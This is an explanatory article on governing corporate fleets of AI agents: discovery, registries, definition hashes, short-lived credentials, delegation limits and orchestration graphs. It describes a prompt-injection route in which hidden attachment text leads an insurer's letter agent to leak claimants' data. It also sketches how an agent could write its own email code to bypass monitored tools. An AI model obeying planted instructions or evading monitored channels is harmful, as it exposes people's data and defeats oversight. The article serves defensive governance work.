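# Governing fleets of AI agents in companies: orchestration graphs, control planes and board reporting

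## What is a fleet of AI agents, and why is it hard to govern?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot might explain a company's refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer. A company's agent fleet is all the agents that act for it, whether it built them, bought them or received them inside other software. To govern the fleet, the company has to know which agents exist, decide what each may do, enforce those limits, and show afterwards what happened. Companies have long done this for employees and ordinary programs, but the arrangements they use for either don't suit agents well.

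There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA instead describes agents by their common features. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. This loose description works well enough for explaining how agents work, but it makes them hard for surveyors to count.

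### One task, followed step by step

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a manager who asks an agent to prepare a quarterly report. The agent starts with the request and its developers' standing instructions on its role and limits. The model drafts a plan. It cannot read the company's sales records directly, so it calls a tool, a function that lets the agent read or change something outside the model. The tool returns the records as text, which is added to the material the model uses to choose its next step. The agent then queries the finance system, fetches competitors' prices from the web, draws charts and emails the finished report. If it has memory, which is stored information it can retrieve later, it may reuse the layout the manager liked last quarter.

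The sequence of steps is the agent's execution path, which nobody writes in advance. On a second run, the same agent may query the finance system twice or skip the web search. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

How much an agent can do depends on two things that are easy to confuse, which IMDA calls action-space (the range of actions its tools and permissions allow) and autonomy (its freedom to decide how to reach the goal). A reporting agent that can only read from one database has a small action-space, however freely it plans. An agent that can make payments has a good deal of power, even if a detailed written procedure leaves it little autonomy. Agents that operate a computer and browser as a person does have the largest action-spaces, since they can reach almost anything a person at that screen could.

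A company can also split the work among several agents. Each then needs only the permissions for its own part, so the agent that browses the web never has to touch the finance system. Orchestration is the assignment and sequencing of work among agents, tools and people. Delegation is the passing of a task, and of authority to do it, from a person or agent to another agent. IMDA describes three simple arrangements:

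- **Sequential:** agents work down a line. One gathers the figures, the next analyses them, another writes the report, and each takes the previous agent's output as its input.
- **Supervisor:** one agent holds the overall task and calls specialist agents when it needs them, much as it would call a tool.
- **Swarm:** agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as the need arises.

A sequential arrangement suits a job with settled steps, while a swarm may suit an open-ended inquiry better, and some jobs need a mixture. Agents can communicate with tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced, and with each other through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard Google introduced.

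### Where the control plane comes from

The term "control plane" comes from network engineering. A router's control plane exchanges information with other routers and builds a table of where to send traffic for each destination. Its data plane forwards each packet according to that table. Separating the two lets the router forward packets very fast while the slower work of choosing routes continues, and it gives an operator one place to change policy.

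Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, applied the idea to computing in general. An operator declares a desired state, such as five running copies of a web server. The control plane assigns the copies to machines, monitors them and replaces any that fail, while the machines handle the web requests.

Sellers of agent software have borrowed the distinction. IBM, which sells such software, defines the data plane in *What is an agent control plane?* as where each agent runs its tasks and uses its tools, and the control plane as the layer above that deploys, monitors and governs the agents. In its procurement example, the data plane has one agent gathering estimates from vendors, another evaluating prices and a third submitting approvals. The control plane puts these steps in order, enforces the approval policy and logs the decisions.

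The analogy with a router is imperfect because an agent makes decisions in the data plane, where a router only follows its table, and the agent may take a step for which nobody wrote a rule. An operator therefore cannot configure a fleet once and leave it to run. Some component has to check actions as agents propose them, which is why the control planes on sale combine a registry, the central record of agents, with software that enforces rules while the agents work.

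### Why existing controls fit badly

A large company already has a staff directory, role-based permissions, gateways between its systems, and logs. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that these tools suit employees, who join and leave, and software services, which engineers install once and run for months. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds a control plane, and they offer design reasoning but no measured outcomes. Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom list the company Kyvvu as an affiliation, also present no experiments. Their arguments depend on how agents work, and most of them hold up when checked against the quarterly report.

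If a conventional program handles a case correctly in testing, it will probably handle the same case correctly after release. The reporting agent may take a different path the next time, with more or fewer steps, so there is no single behaviour to approve before release. A company can still use tests to measure how often an agent goes wrong, but not to determine what it will do on a given day.

Permissions work poorly for agents because the model chooses its tools during the task. A conventional permission system can check whether an account may read the customer database and whether it may send email. The reporting agent needs both permissions. If it reads confidential figures and then emails an outside address, the company may have a data leak, even though each step was allowed. Most access control implementations don't take earlier actions into account. Oswal and Cadeddu point out a related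 weakness in gateways: a rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not determine which payments it may make, because the amount and the recipient are inside the request.

Agents are also harder to identify. Some exist only for one task, and requiring a person to register them first will either delay the work or tempt staff to skip registration. A common workaround is to lend the agent an employee's credentials, but every later log then attributes the agent's actions to that employee. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), from the analyst firm Forrester, describes other agents that run for hours, days or even months. A company has time to register these properly, but someone must oversee a far longer series of actions. A fleet is likely to contain both kinds.

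In practice, anyone who can call an API (the interface through which one program requests services from another) can create an agent without permission. Oswal and Cadeddu conclude that companies should measure their agent populations, since a list of declared agents covers "the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one". This seems right, and it limits every control in the later stages of governance, because even a rule that works perfectly on registered agents has no effect on unregistered ones.

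Finally, agents affect one another. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that keeps its advisory and trading sides apart with an information barrier. An advisory agent reads restricted data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they breach the barrier, and only someone who could see what both agents had done would notice.

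The same authors warn that an agent that can write and run code could write its own function for sending email and so bypass the email tool that the company monitors, a hazard that conventional software seldom poses. In March 2026 they judged this an emerging concern, because most agents in companies could not run code without restrictions. That is less reassuring now. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by June, 31 percent of respondents from large companies said their organisations were scaling software coding agents, though many of these agents may well work inside restricted environments.

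The older controls are still useful. IMDA regards the underlying risks as familiar, a mixture of ordinary software vulnerabilities and known failings of language models appearing in new places. An agent without an email tool or any other route to the outside cannot email a confidential file, whatever path it takes. There is a case for supplementing these controls with a layer that can take the whole path into account.

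### How many agents do companies run?

IBM's *AI agent sprawl* defines sprawl as the uncontrolled proliferation of agents across an organisation. It happens when teams deploy agents for their own needs without a company-wide plan, and it results in agents that duplicate one another's work. Most writing on the subject opens with a forecast from the advisory firm Gartner (2026) that the average global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner, which sells advice on managing this growth, does not explain in its announcement how it made the forecast.

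Other counts differ widely from this one. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) puts the average at 12 agents per organisation, with growth of 67 percent, to about 20, expected within two years. The figures come from a survey of 1,050 IT managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, conducted in October and November 2025. Salesforce sells agents and the software that connects them. Jitterbit (2026), which also sells integration software, found an average of 28 agents among its respondents, who expected 40 by the end of the year. VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents* reports that Microsoft can see more than 500,000 agents in its own corporate environment.

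People are probably counting different things, because differences in company size cannot explain a spread like that. An IT manager who answers a survey probably thinks of the systems that the department knows about and supports, while an automated inventory can pick up every small assistant that an employee has set up. A fleet count therefore means very little without the rule used to count the agents. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* counts an agent as active if it is in production and has had one engagement with a user, or one autonomous run, in 28 days. Microsoft, another seller of control planes, based the headline figure on its own November 2025 usage data for agents built with its low-code tools. A single assistant that one employee consulted once could apparently put a company in the 80 percent.

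### How far have adoption and governance got?

Adoption surveys address the easier question of whether a company has agents in serious use at all. The best documented, by Tinkoff and colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey, gathered answers from 1,719 participants between 4 May and 8 June 2026. It defined agents as systems built on foundation models and "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps". Among respondents at organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more, 40 percent said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The figures rely on respondents' descriptions of their employers, and McKinsey sells advice on deploying AI, but the sample and the wording are public.

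The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), seems to show much lower adoption, with scaled use of agents below 10 percent in nearly every business function. Its charts draw on McKinsey's 2025 survey, so they are not an independent check, and the numbers are low because they cover each function separately. The 2026 survey shows the same pattern, with IT highest at 12 percent. By the middle of 2026, agents had reached many large companies but had spread widely within few of them.

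Newspapers and researchers often cite a quarterly survey by the accounting and advisory firm KPMG, but its numbers require more care. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* for the third quarter of 2026, 62 percent of organisations had reached some stage of agent use, up from 53 percent in the previous quarter. One passage describes that stage as deployment, while another describes it as "building, testing, or deploying", which is a much weaker claim. The survey's web page gives no sample size. The previous quarter's survey, KPMG's *Quarterly AI Pulse Survey* (2026), had 204 respondents, all leaders at US organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more. If the newer sample was about as large, and random, chance alone could produce the nine-point gap.

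Chance does not explain everything. The share of US companies with multi-agent systems rose from 6 to 25 percent in a single quarter, though the wording again shifts between developing such systems and having deployed them. In March, when the US figure was 6 percent, KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) reported that 27 percent of companies across 20 countries were already orchestrating multiple agents. An earlier wave, KPMG's *Quarterly Pulse Survey* of 130 US leaders, recorded a fall in agent deployment from 42 to 26 percent in one quarter. It seems unlikely that so many companies switched their agents off. Executives more probably changed their minds about what counted as "deployed". Kaptein and colleagues cite a figure from the same wave, that 75 percent of leaders put security, compliance and auditability first among their requirements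 for deploying agents. The figure does not show how many have met those requirements.

Figures on the quality of governance diverge even more:

| Source | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Organisations that think they have the right agent governance | 13% |
| Salesforce | Organisations with a central governance framework and formal oversight for agents | 54% |
| KPMG | Leaders confident in their ability to manage AI risks at scale | 73% |

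Gartner gives no sample for its figure, and the KPMG question concerns AI in general. A firm could belong to all but the first group and still be unable to list its agents. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) comes closer to an assessment. Between December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey surveyed people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations, and scored their answers on its own four-level scale. Only about 30 percent of the organisations reached level three or higher in governing agents. The respondents were partly assessing their own work, which if anything should raise the scores, so 30 percent probably overstates how many companies have mature controls, at least among those that took part.

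The evidence on agents outside any official programme is even thinner. Microsoft states that 29 percent of employees have turned to unsanctioned agents for work. The figure comes from a survey it commissioned in July 2025 of more than 1,700 data security professionals, so it may reflect that profession more than office workers in general. VentureBeat then reported the figure in a subheading as nearly a third of the agents in Fortune 500 companies lacking approval, which is a different claim that the survey does not support.

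## How does a company find its agents and establish who they are?

To get a better figure than a survey can give, a company has to look for its own agents, and no single record lists them all. An agent leaves evidence wherever someone writes it, runs it or gives it access to something, and each place shows a different part of the fleet.

### Where to look

Source code is the easiest place to start. A scanner searches the company's repositories for calls to model providers and for libraries used to build agents. It can find an agent before release, and it usually identifies someone to ask about it, because repositories record who wrote the code. It also finds agents that never ran outside a developer's tests. It misses agents that staff built in low-code tools and agents that came with purchased software.

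Deployment records list the programs running on the company's servers and cloud accounts, so they show which of the agents in the code are live. It is harder to tell from them which programs are agents, because a container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) looks much the same from outside whatever it holds. The records also cover only the infrastructure that the IT department manages. Employees commonly run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, and *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this makes a central record of agent identities hard to keep.

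Lists of issued credentials are probably the most informative source, because an agent that cannot log in to anything can do little harm. They cover API keys, accounts created for software, and the permissions employees grant when they connect an app to their mail or files. However, the lists do not show an agent that uses an employee's login, and several agents that share one API key appear as a single entry.

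Network monitoring can reveal undeclared agents, including some on laptops, because most agents have to call a model provider. A steady stream of calls at three in the morning is unlikely to come from a person using a chatbot. At busier times, agents are harder to distinguish from people because encryption hides the content of the calls. An agent in a vendor's cloud calls its model from the vendor's servers, so those calls don't cross the customer's network.

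That leaves the vendors' administration consoles, which are often the only place where a customer can see the agents inside software it has bought. Each console covers one product and uses that vendor's definition of an agent, so a company that buys from forty vendors may have to check forty consoles.

If a control plane is already running, refused actions provide further clues. The system that Oswal and Cadeddu built refuses any action that nobody has defined, and records the refusal. An operator might learn from these records that agents are trying to issue refunds the company never planned for. The system keeps one row for each type of action, so that an agent that keeps retrying can't fill the table. It stores the names of the action's parameters but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive. The records reveal new behaviour only by agents that already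 use the control plane.

### Comparing the sources

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that finding candidates is the easy part, and that discovery is useful for the disagreements it reveals between sources. An agent that exists only in code does no harm, but a running program whose credential appears in no code is a much larger problem, because someone gave it access and no official project accounts for it. The table extends their reasoning to other mismatches.

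| Where the agent appears | Where it is missing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Deployment records | The team abandoned it or has yet to release it |
| Credentials in use | Code and deployment records | Someone built it outside official channels, or stole a key |
| Traffic to a model provider | Issued credentials | It works under an employee's login |
| Registry | Network traffic and recent logins | It has stopped running but still has permissions |

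A company might find that a key issued two years ago for a reporting project was used to read the customer database thousands of times last night, yet the key appears in no repository or deployment record. The security team can trace who requested the key and which machine the calls came from. If that fails, revoking the key tends to prompt the owner to come forward, but it also breaks whatever depended on the key.

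Many apparent disagreements will be mistakes in matching. An agent might appear as "invoice-helper" in the repository, under a container's serial number in the cloud platform and under an account name in the login system. Until someone connects the three names, one agent looks like three. Oswal and Cadeddu had to map names even within their own product, where one agent has different names in storage, in the audit log and in policies.

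The overlap between sources also gives a rough estimate of how many agents they have all missed, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose code and deployment scans find 200 agents, network monitoring finds 150, and 100 appear in both. Monitoring then found half of the agents known from the scans. If it found half of all agents, the total is 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300. The combined list has 250 agents, so about 50 are missing. This assumes that the methods miss agents independently, which they seldom do. Both are likely to miss agents in vendors' clouds, so the true total is probably higher.

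An empty list of unknown agents may mean that the scanner has stopped working. Oswal and Cadeddu repeatedly found components of their own system that showed as healthy but could not function. Their agent scanner is a tested library, but nothing in the running product calls it. A company can test its discovery process by occasionally planting an unregistered agent and measuring how long it takes to find it.

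### What belongs in the registry

Once a company has found an agent, it needs a record that someone can act on. There is no settled list of fields. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper from February, asked the public which metadata is essential. Kaptein and colleagues propose a purpose, a risk classification, an owner, the agent's tools and a hash of its definition, and their design rejects an agent at deployment if its purpose, risk classification or owner is missing. IMDA wants one central system to issue every agent's identity and track the permissions attached to it. Combining these proposals with what discovery needs, a good entry would hold:

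- a unique identifier that the company never reuses, with the agent's names in other systems
- a named owner and the business purpose
- the risk classification
- the model, instructions and tools, with version numbers
- its permissions, and whether it acts alone, for particular users, or both
- its origin, including the vendor if the company bought it
- its status (active, suspended or retired) and the date of the last review
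- the hash of its current definition

IMDA would allow an agent's identity to be tied to a supervising agent. This can work for agents that exist for one task, provided the supervising agent's own entry leads to a person or a department. Otherwise an investigator could trace ownership from one agent to the next without ever reaching anyone accountable for them.

A registry needs to keep the fields that change separate from the fixed ones. *AgentHub* (2025) describes a prototype registry that stores each version of an agent's definition permanently under its hash and keeps the status and supporting evidence in a separate record. A company can then retire an agent or add a test result without changing the definition that the hash identifies.

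### How a hash reveals a change

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. At registration, the company stores the hash of the agent's definition. The control plane later hashes the running definition and compares the two hashes.

For example, an invoice agent's instructions might require a person to approve anything above $1,000. If someone raises the threshold to $10,000 to clear a backlog and tells nobody, the agent keeps its name, owner and credentials, and its logins look normal, but its hash no longer matches the registered one. A legitimate change would have gone through registration again, which retires the old hash and records a new one.

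Kaptein and colleagues make the comparison at the start of each task. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends making it every time the agent is invoked, and suspending the agent after a mismatch until someone has reviewed the change. The more frequent check seems worthwhile for an agent that runs for days. However, correcting a typo would suspend the agent just as removing an approval limit would, so a team that edits its prompts every day will need a quick way to register them.

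Checking an agent's definition against a reference hash is reliable only if the reference hash is protected from tampering. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that stops an installation if a downloaded agent definition has the wrong hash. It also stamps the local list of installed components, by default with a key stored on the same machine. The stamp catches accidental edits, but a hostile program running under the same user account could read the key and forge it. The reference hash therefore belongs somewhere that neither the agent nor its developers can write to.

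A hash also covers only what goes into it. The model reads tool descriptions when it chooses an action, so editing one can change the agent's behaviour without changing its code. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that conventional checks on software components do not cover these descriptions. A company can add them to the hashed definition, but it cannot hash a vendor's model, which may change while keeping the same name. Oswal and Cadeddu's own control plane does not yet check what an agent consists of before authorising an action.

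### Unapproved agents and agents inside bought software

Discovery will turn up agents that nobody approved, and many firms do little to prevent them. In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a selected group of the largest. APRA (2026) reported that staff were using AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases the firms relied on written policy, or on detecting misuse afterwards, instead of technical restrictions. Such restrictions might include blocking unapproved model providers on the network, or requiring an administrator's consent before an outside app can connect to company mail.

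Blocking alone may push staff towards personal laptops and accounts, where agents are hardest to find. Staff often take the unofficial route because it is quicker. NIST notes that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. It also argues that the secure path must be the easy one for consumers, and the same is probably true for employees. If registering a low-risk agent takes five minutes and gives it a working credential, employees have some reason to register it.

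A company may have approved a software product years before the vendor added an agent to it. APRA warns that customers often cannot see which models and suppliers such features use. It also found that contracts often lagged behind practice, with few specific terms on audit rights or model changes. Without such terms, a registry entry for an embedded agent may contain little more than the vendor's name and the date the company discovered the agent.

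The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, by default allows agentic features in bought software to act only within that vendor's own system, according to a case study that IMDA published. An agent in a sales product could update records there, but could not act in MSD's finance system. The reasoning is that a vendor has tested its agent inside its own product, while nobody may have thoroughly tested actions across several platforms. The rule is attractive because MSD can apply it without understanding how each vendor's agent works. It does not prevent harm inside the product, where a sales agent might still damage every customer record it can reach. The case study gives no figures on incidents or on how often MSD grants exceptions.

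### Proving which agent is calling

A registry entry is of little use if the company cannot link it to the agent's activity on its systems. Suppose Maria, a finance manager, lends an agent her password. The log records the agent's payments as hers, and she cannot prove otherwise. NIST stresses this problem in finance and health care, where firms need records that the person responsible cannot plausibly deny. The agent can also reach everything Maria can, whether or not its task requires it, and the company cannot lock it out without locking her out too.

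Giving the agent its own permanent API key solves only part of the problem. The key does not prove who is presenting it, so anyone who copies it can use it, and NIST notes that developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs. A better method relies on short-lived credentials that the agent receives because of what it is and where it runs. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, supports this approach, and Oswal and Cadeddu use it as follows:

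1. The agent starts in a container, with a small helper program beside it.
2. An identity service inspects the container from outside. It reads facts that the agent cannot choose for itself, such as what the program is, where it is running and under which service account.
3. If the facts match a registered entry, the service signs a credential that names the agent and expires within minutes. The helper program keeps renewing it.
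4. When the agent calls the payments system, each side proves its identity to the other as they open an encrypted connection. The payments system checks the signature and the expiry time, and confirms that the caller holds the matching private key.

To withdraw access, the operator stops renewing the credential. Someone has to register each type of agent beforehand, but nobody has to register each copy by hand. The payments system must also take the agent's name from the connection itself. If it accepts a name written in the agent's message, the agent can impersonate anyone.

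Oswal and Cadeddu call the helper program the largest obstacle to adoption they have met, because every governed agent needs an extra container and a change to its deployment. The credential also lets the payments system identify the running program but not check its instructions. If someone secretly raised the approval limit in an invoice agent's instructions, the agent would still receive a valid credential, so the company also needs the hash check.

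### Acting for Maria, and acting alone

The same agent may summarise invoices when Maria asks and reconcile accounts by itself every night. IMDA recommends recording, each time the agent acts, whether it is acting alone or for someone else. When it acts alone, its own permissions apply and its registered owner answers for the result. When it acts for Maria, the record should name both Maria and the agent, and the agent should be able to do only what both are permitted to do. As a rule of thumb, IMDA says people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

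Confusing an agent's own authority with that of the user it is acting for can let the user bypass the company's permissions. An HR agent may need access to every salary to run the payroll. If a junior employee asks it what a colleague earns and the agent looks up the answer under its own authority, the employee gets a figure that the HR system would not have shown them. This can happen even though nobody stole a credential and the agent stayed within its own permissions. The agent should have used the employee's permissions for the lookup, because it was acting for the employee.

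### Passing authority down a chain

Delegation adds steps. Maria asks a purchasing agent to settle a supplier's $4,000 invoice, and the purchasing agent delegates the payment to a payment agent.

| Party | General limit | Authority for this task | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Payments up to $10,000; all regional invoices | The same | While she holds the post |
| Purchasing agent | Payments up to $5,000; all supplier invoices | One payment of $4,000 to this supplier; this supplier's invoices | Until the end of the day |
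| Payment agent | Payments up to $50,000; no invoices | One payment of $4,000 to this supplier | Ten minutes |

At each step k, the authority of the agent receiving the task, Aₖ, is the intersection of three sets: the authority of the party delegating the task (Aₖ₋₁), the agent's general limit (Pₖ) and what the task requires (Tₖ). That is, Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Pₖ ∩ Tₖ, where A₀ is Maria's authority. An intersection cannot be larger than any of its parts, so authority never grows as it is delegated. The payment agent's general limit is $50,000. If it acted under that limit here, a compromised purchasing agent could use it to spend far more than Maria is allowed to.

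The formula does not prevent overspending. The purchasing agent could delegate the same $4,000 payment to two payment agents, each with valid authority for one payment, and the supplier would receive $8,000. To prevent this, the payments system has to track whether an agent has already used Maria's permission.

Most companies would build such a chain on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues the app a token listing its scopes, which are permissions defined in advance, such as "make payments". IMDA identifies three weaknesses. Scopes are usually fixed, while an agent's permissions may need to change with the task and the risk. Login systems are generally designed for one individual, while an agent may serve many people with different permissions. They also work poorly when agents create further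 agents, which may create more in turn.

Newer parts of OAuth help with the first of these. One extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token specify details such as an amount and a payee, so a company can authorize "$4,000 to this supplier" if the payments system supports it.

A chain of agents is harder to handle. IMDA advises that authority should generally not be transferable, so the purchasing agent should not hand over its own token. It can instead exchange that token for a new one made out to the payment agent. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from the IT services company Infosys, includes this method in its design. The new token can name Maria, the payment agent and the purchasing agent before it. Under the exchange standard, however, the payments system bases its decision on Maria and the current agent, and treats earlier agents only as background information.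 The standard also lets the authorisation server decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one. A company can program its own server to narrow each new token, but it cannot count on another company's server to do the same. WorkOS, which sells login and identity software, tells customers who depend on long chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

### Where the standards stand

In its August post, NIST encouraged companies to start with the identity standards that already exist. Its assessment covers both those and the ones still in progress:

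| Standard | Use for agents | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE | Limited access for apps; identity for running programs | Available |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Makes a stolen token useless without a matching key | Available |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed permissions | Available |
| AuthZEN | A common way to query an outside policy engine | Available |
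| WIMSE | Program identity across several systems | Emerging |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Access to other apps based on a company login | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the limits of the original request down a chain | In development |
| Agent authenticators from the FIDO Alliance | Tie an agent to its user | Early work |

Transaction Tokens matter most for the payment example, since they are meant to help ensure that authority shrinks as agents pass it on.

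The OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind a widely used login standard, published a white paper on agents in October 2025. Its submission to NIST in March 2026 described a mismatch between what people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have installed (OpenID Foundation, 2026). That same month, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

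NIST's own work is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November, reports that NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project that will demonstrate agent identity in practice as planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. In October, Booth and three colleagues (2026) followed with a second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

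A company can replace shared passwords and permanent keys without waiting for all of this. NIST says the tools to issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens already exist. But APRA found that identity and access management at the firms it examined had "not yet adjusted to nonhuman actors such as AI agents". APRA did not publish how many firms fell short, and some may have caught up since, because it did the work before most of the 2026 guidance appeared. The firms were among Australia's largest financial institutions. Smaller firms have fewer identity specialists, so they were probably no further ahead.

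## How is an orchestration graph drawn, and what can be read from it?

A registry describes agents one at a time, but the harm an agent can do also depends on what it connects to. An orchestration graph maps those connections. Its nodes are agents, tools, data stores and controls, and its edges show which nodes can call, send data to or constrain others. A company can use the graph to work out what a failed agent could affect, or whether an email from a stranger could influence a payment.

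### Nodes and three kinds of edge

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, define a graph of this sort precisely. Their Agent Dependency Graph has six types of node: agents, the prompts that instruct them, the models they run on, the capabilities they can use (mostly tools), memory, and control policies such as a required approval. Memory covers anything that agents store and read back later, so a shared file counts. Three kinds of edge join the nodes:

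- **Composition** edges record what each agent consists of, such as its model, prompt and tools. They have no direction.
- **Control-flow** edges record what an agent can set in motion. An arrow runs from the agent to a tool it can call, or to another agent that can take over the task.
- **Data-flow** edges record where information can travel: from a prompt to an agent, from an agent to a tool and back, from one agent to another in a message, or into memory and out again.

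Each possible transfer of control is a triple (a, g, t), meaning that agent a can start target t subject to control g. If no control applies, an arrow goes directly from a to t. Otherwise, one arrow goes from a to g and another from g to t, so the control appears on the path between them.

Because memory has its own nodes, the graph can connect agents that never exchange a message. If agent 1 writes to a file and agent 2 reads it, the graph contains the route agent 1 → file → agent 2.

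### An insurer with five agents

Suppose an insurer uses five agents to handle claims. Intake reads claimants' emails and hands each claim to Document, which extracts the facts from the attachments. Document hands off to Fraud, and Fraud hands off to Payment, which can send money only after a person approves. Document also writes its findings to a shared file of open claims. No other agent calls Letter. A timer starts it every evening, and it reads the file and emails claimants about their claims.

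| Connection | Kind of edge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's email → Intake | Data | None |
| Intake → Document | Control and data | None |
| Document → Fraud | Control and data | None |
| Fraud → Payment | Control and data | None |
| Payment → bank transfer | Control and data | A person's approval |
| Document → claim file | Data | None |
| Claim file → Letter | Data | None |
| Letter → outgoing mail | Control and data | None |

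An agent's blast radius is everything it could affect, directly or through others, if it failed or an attacker took it over. A reader can find it by following every arrow that leads away from the agent, then every arrow from each node reached, until no new nodes appear. On a map that shows only handoffs, the arrows from Document lead to Fraud and then to Payment, so its blast radius contains two agents. Adding the claim file to the map brings in a third agent, Letter, by the route Document → claim file → Letter.

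Letter is also the agent that can do harm without anyone's approval. The full map contains the route claimant's email → Intake → Document → claim file → Letter → outgoing mail. Anyone can write the first email, and there is no control before the letter goes out. A fraudster could hide text in an attachment telling whoever handles the claim to include other claimants' details in the reply. If Document copies that text into the file, Letter may follow it. An honest mistake can take the same route, for example if Document reads $4,000 as $40,000. The person who approves payments may notice, but by then Letter may have promised the claimant $40,000.

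The insurer could require a person to approve each letter before it is sent, though Document's blast radius would still be three agents. The insurer could also restrict what Letter can read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, rates structured handoffs among the most effective technical controls. In a structured handoff, agents pass fixed fields instead of free text. If Letter received only a claim number, a status and an amount, a claimant's hidden instructions could not reach it, but the wrong amount still could.

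Composition edges reveal failures that do not travel along arrows. If Document and Fraud run on the same model, a bad update could damage both, and Fraud may be poor at catching Document's mistakes. Even different models share blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

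A map of handoffs may leave out most of the connections between agents in a typical company. In a 2026 Australian consultation with firms in insurance, financial services and online marketplaces, Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Agents working for different employees were more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars or code. Such a firm's handoff map might have hardly any arrows, even if its agents regularly edit the same documents. KPMG's surveys suggest that deliberate coordination is more common, but they were loosely worded.

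### Drawing the graph from code

Wang, Hou and colleagues built a tool, also called AgentFlow, that draws these graphs from source code. Conventional program analysis tends to miss the connections because they look like settings. For example, a developer may list an email tool in an agent's definition without writing any line that calls it. The framework (the library that runs the agent) later lets the model call anything on the list.

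AgentFlow therefore starts with a catalogue of 143 constructs that create agents, tools or connections in five frameworks. It finds these constructs in the code, traces each name back to its definition, and draws the edges within each agent and then between agents. Nobody can know in advance which connections the model will use, so the graph includes every connection the code permits, even those a given run never uses.

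The test covered 5,399 Python projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, of which 3,823 used LangChain or LangGraph. The other frameworks were CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. Half of the projects took about 14 seconds or less. On a sample of 60 projects, Wang, Hou and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two existing tools:

| Tool | Projects analysed | Median nodes | Median edges | Data-flow edges in the sample |
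|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 17 | 28 | 1,222 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 4 | 0 | None |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 2.5 | 2 | None |

Neither of the older tools draws data-flow edges, so neither could have found the insurer's route through the claim file. But these results are only counts, and the paper gives no error rate for the graphs, even though a tool that draws more edges may also draw more wrong ones.

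The evidence on accuracy is better for one use of the graph, searching for risky routes from prompts to tools. The search looks for prompts whose text can reach an agent that can pass it to a sensitive tool. It found 4,357 such routes in 238 projects (4.4 percent). The routes led to tools that send something outside in 129 projects, to files in 74, to database queries in 42 and to running commands or code in 41. Some projects are in more than one group.

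Two of the researchers checked 100 reported routes by hand and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, text could reach the tool, but the tool was fairly harmless, such as a restricted calculator. They also examined 100 agents with powerful tools that AgentFlow had not flagged, and found risks in nine. There are probably far more unflagged agents than flagged ones, so the total number of missed risks could be substantial. The search, as the paper defines it, also reports routes that pass through an approval, so some of the 238 projects may already have a control in place.

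AgentFlow's biggest limitation for a company is that its map covers mainly the work of the company's own developers. It does not analyse finished products such as Claude Code or low-code agents such as those built in Dify, and like any scan of source code, it misses agents inside bought software. It also does worse on structures that developers invented themselves.

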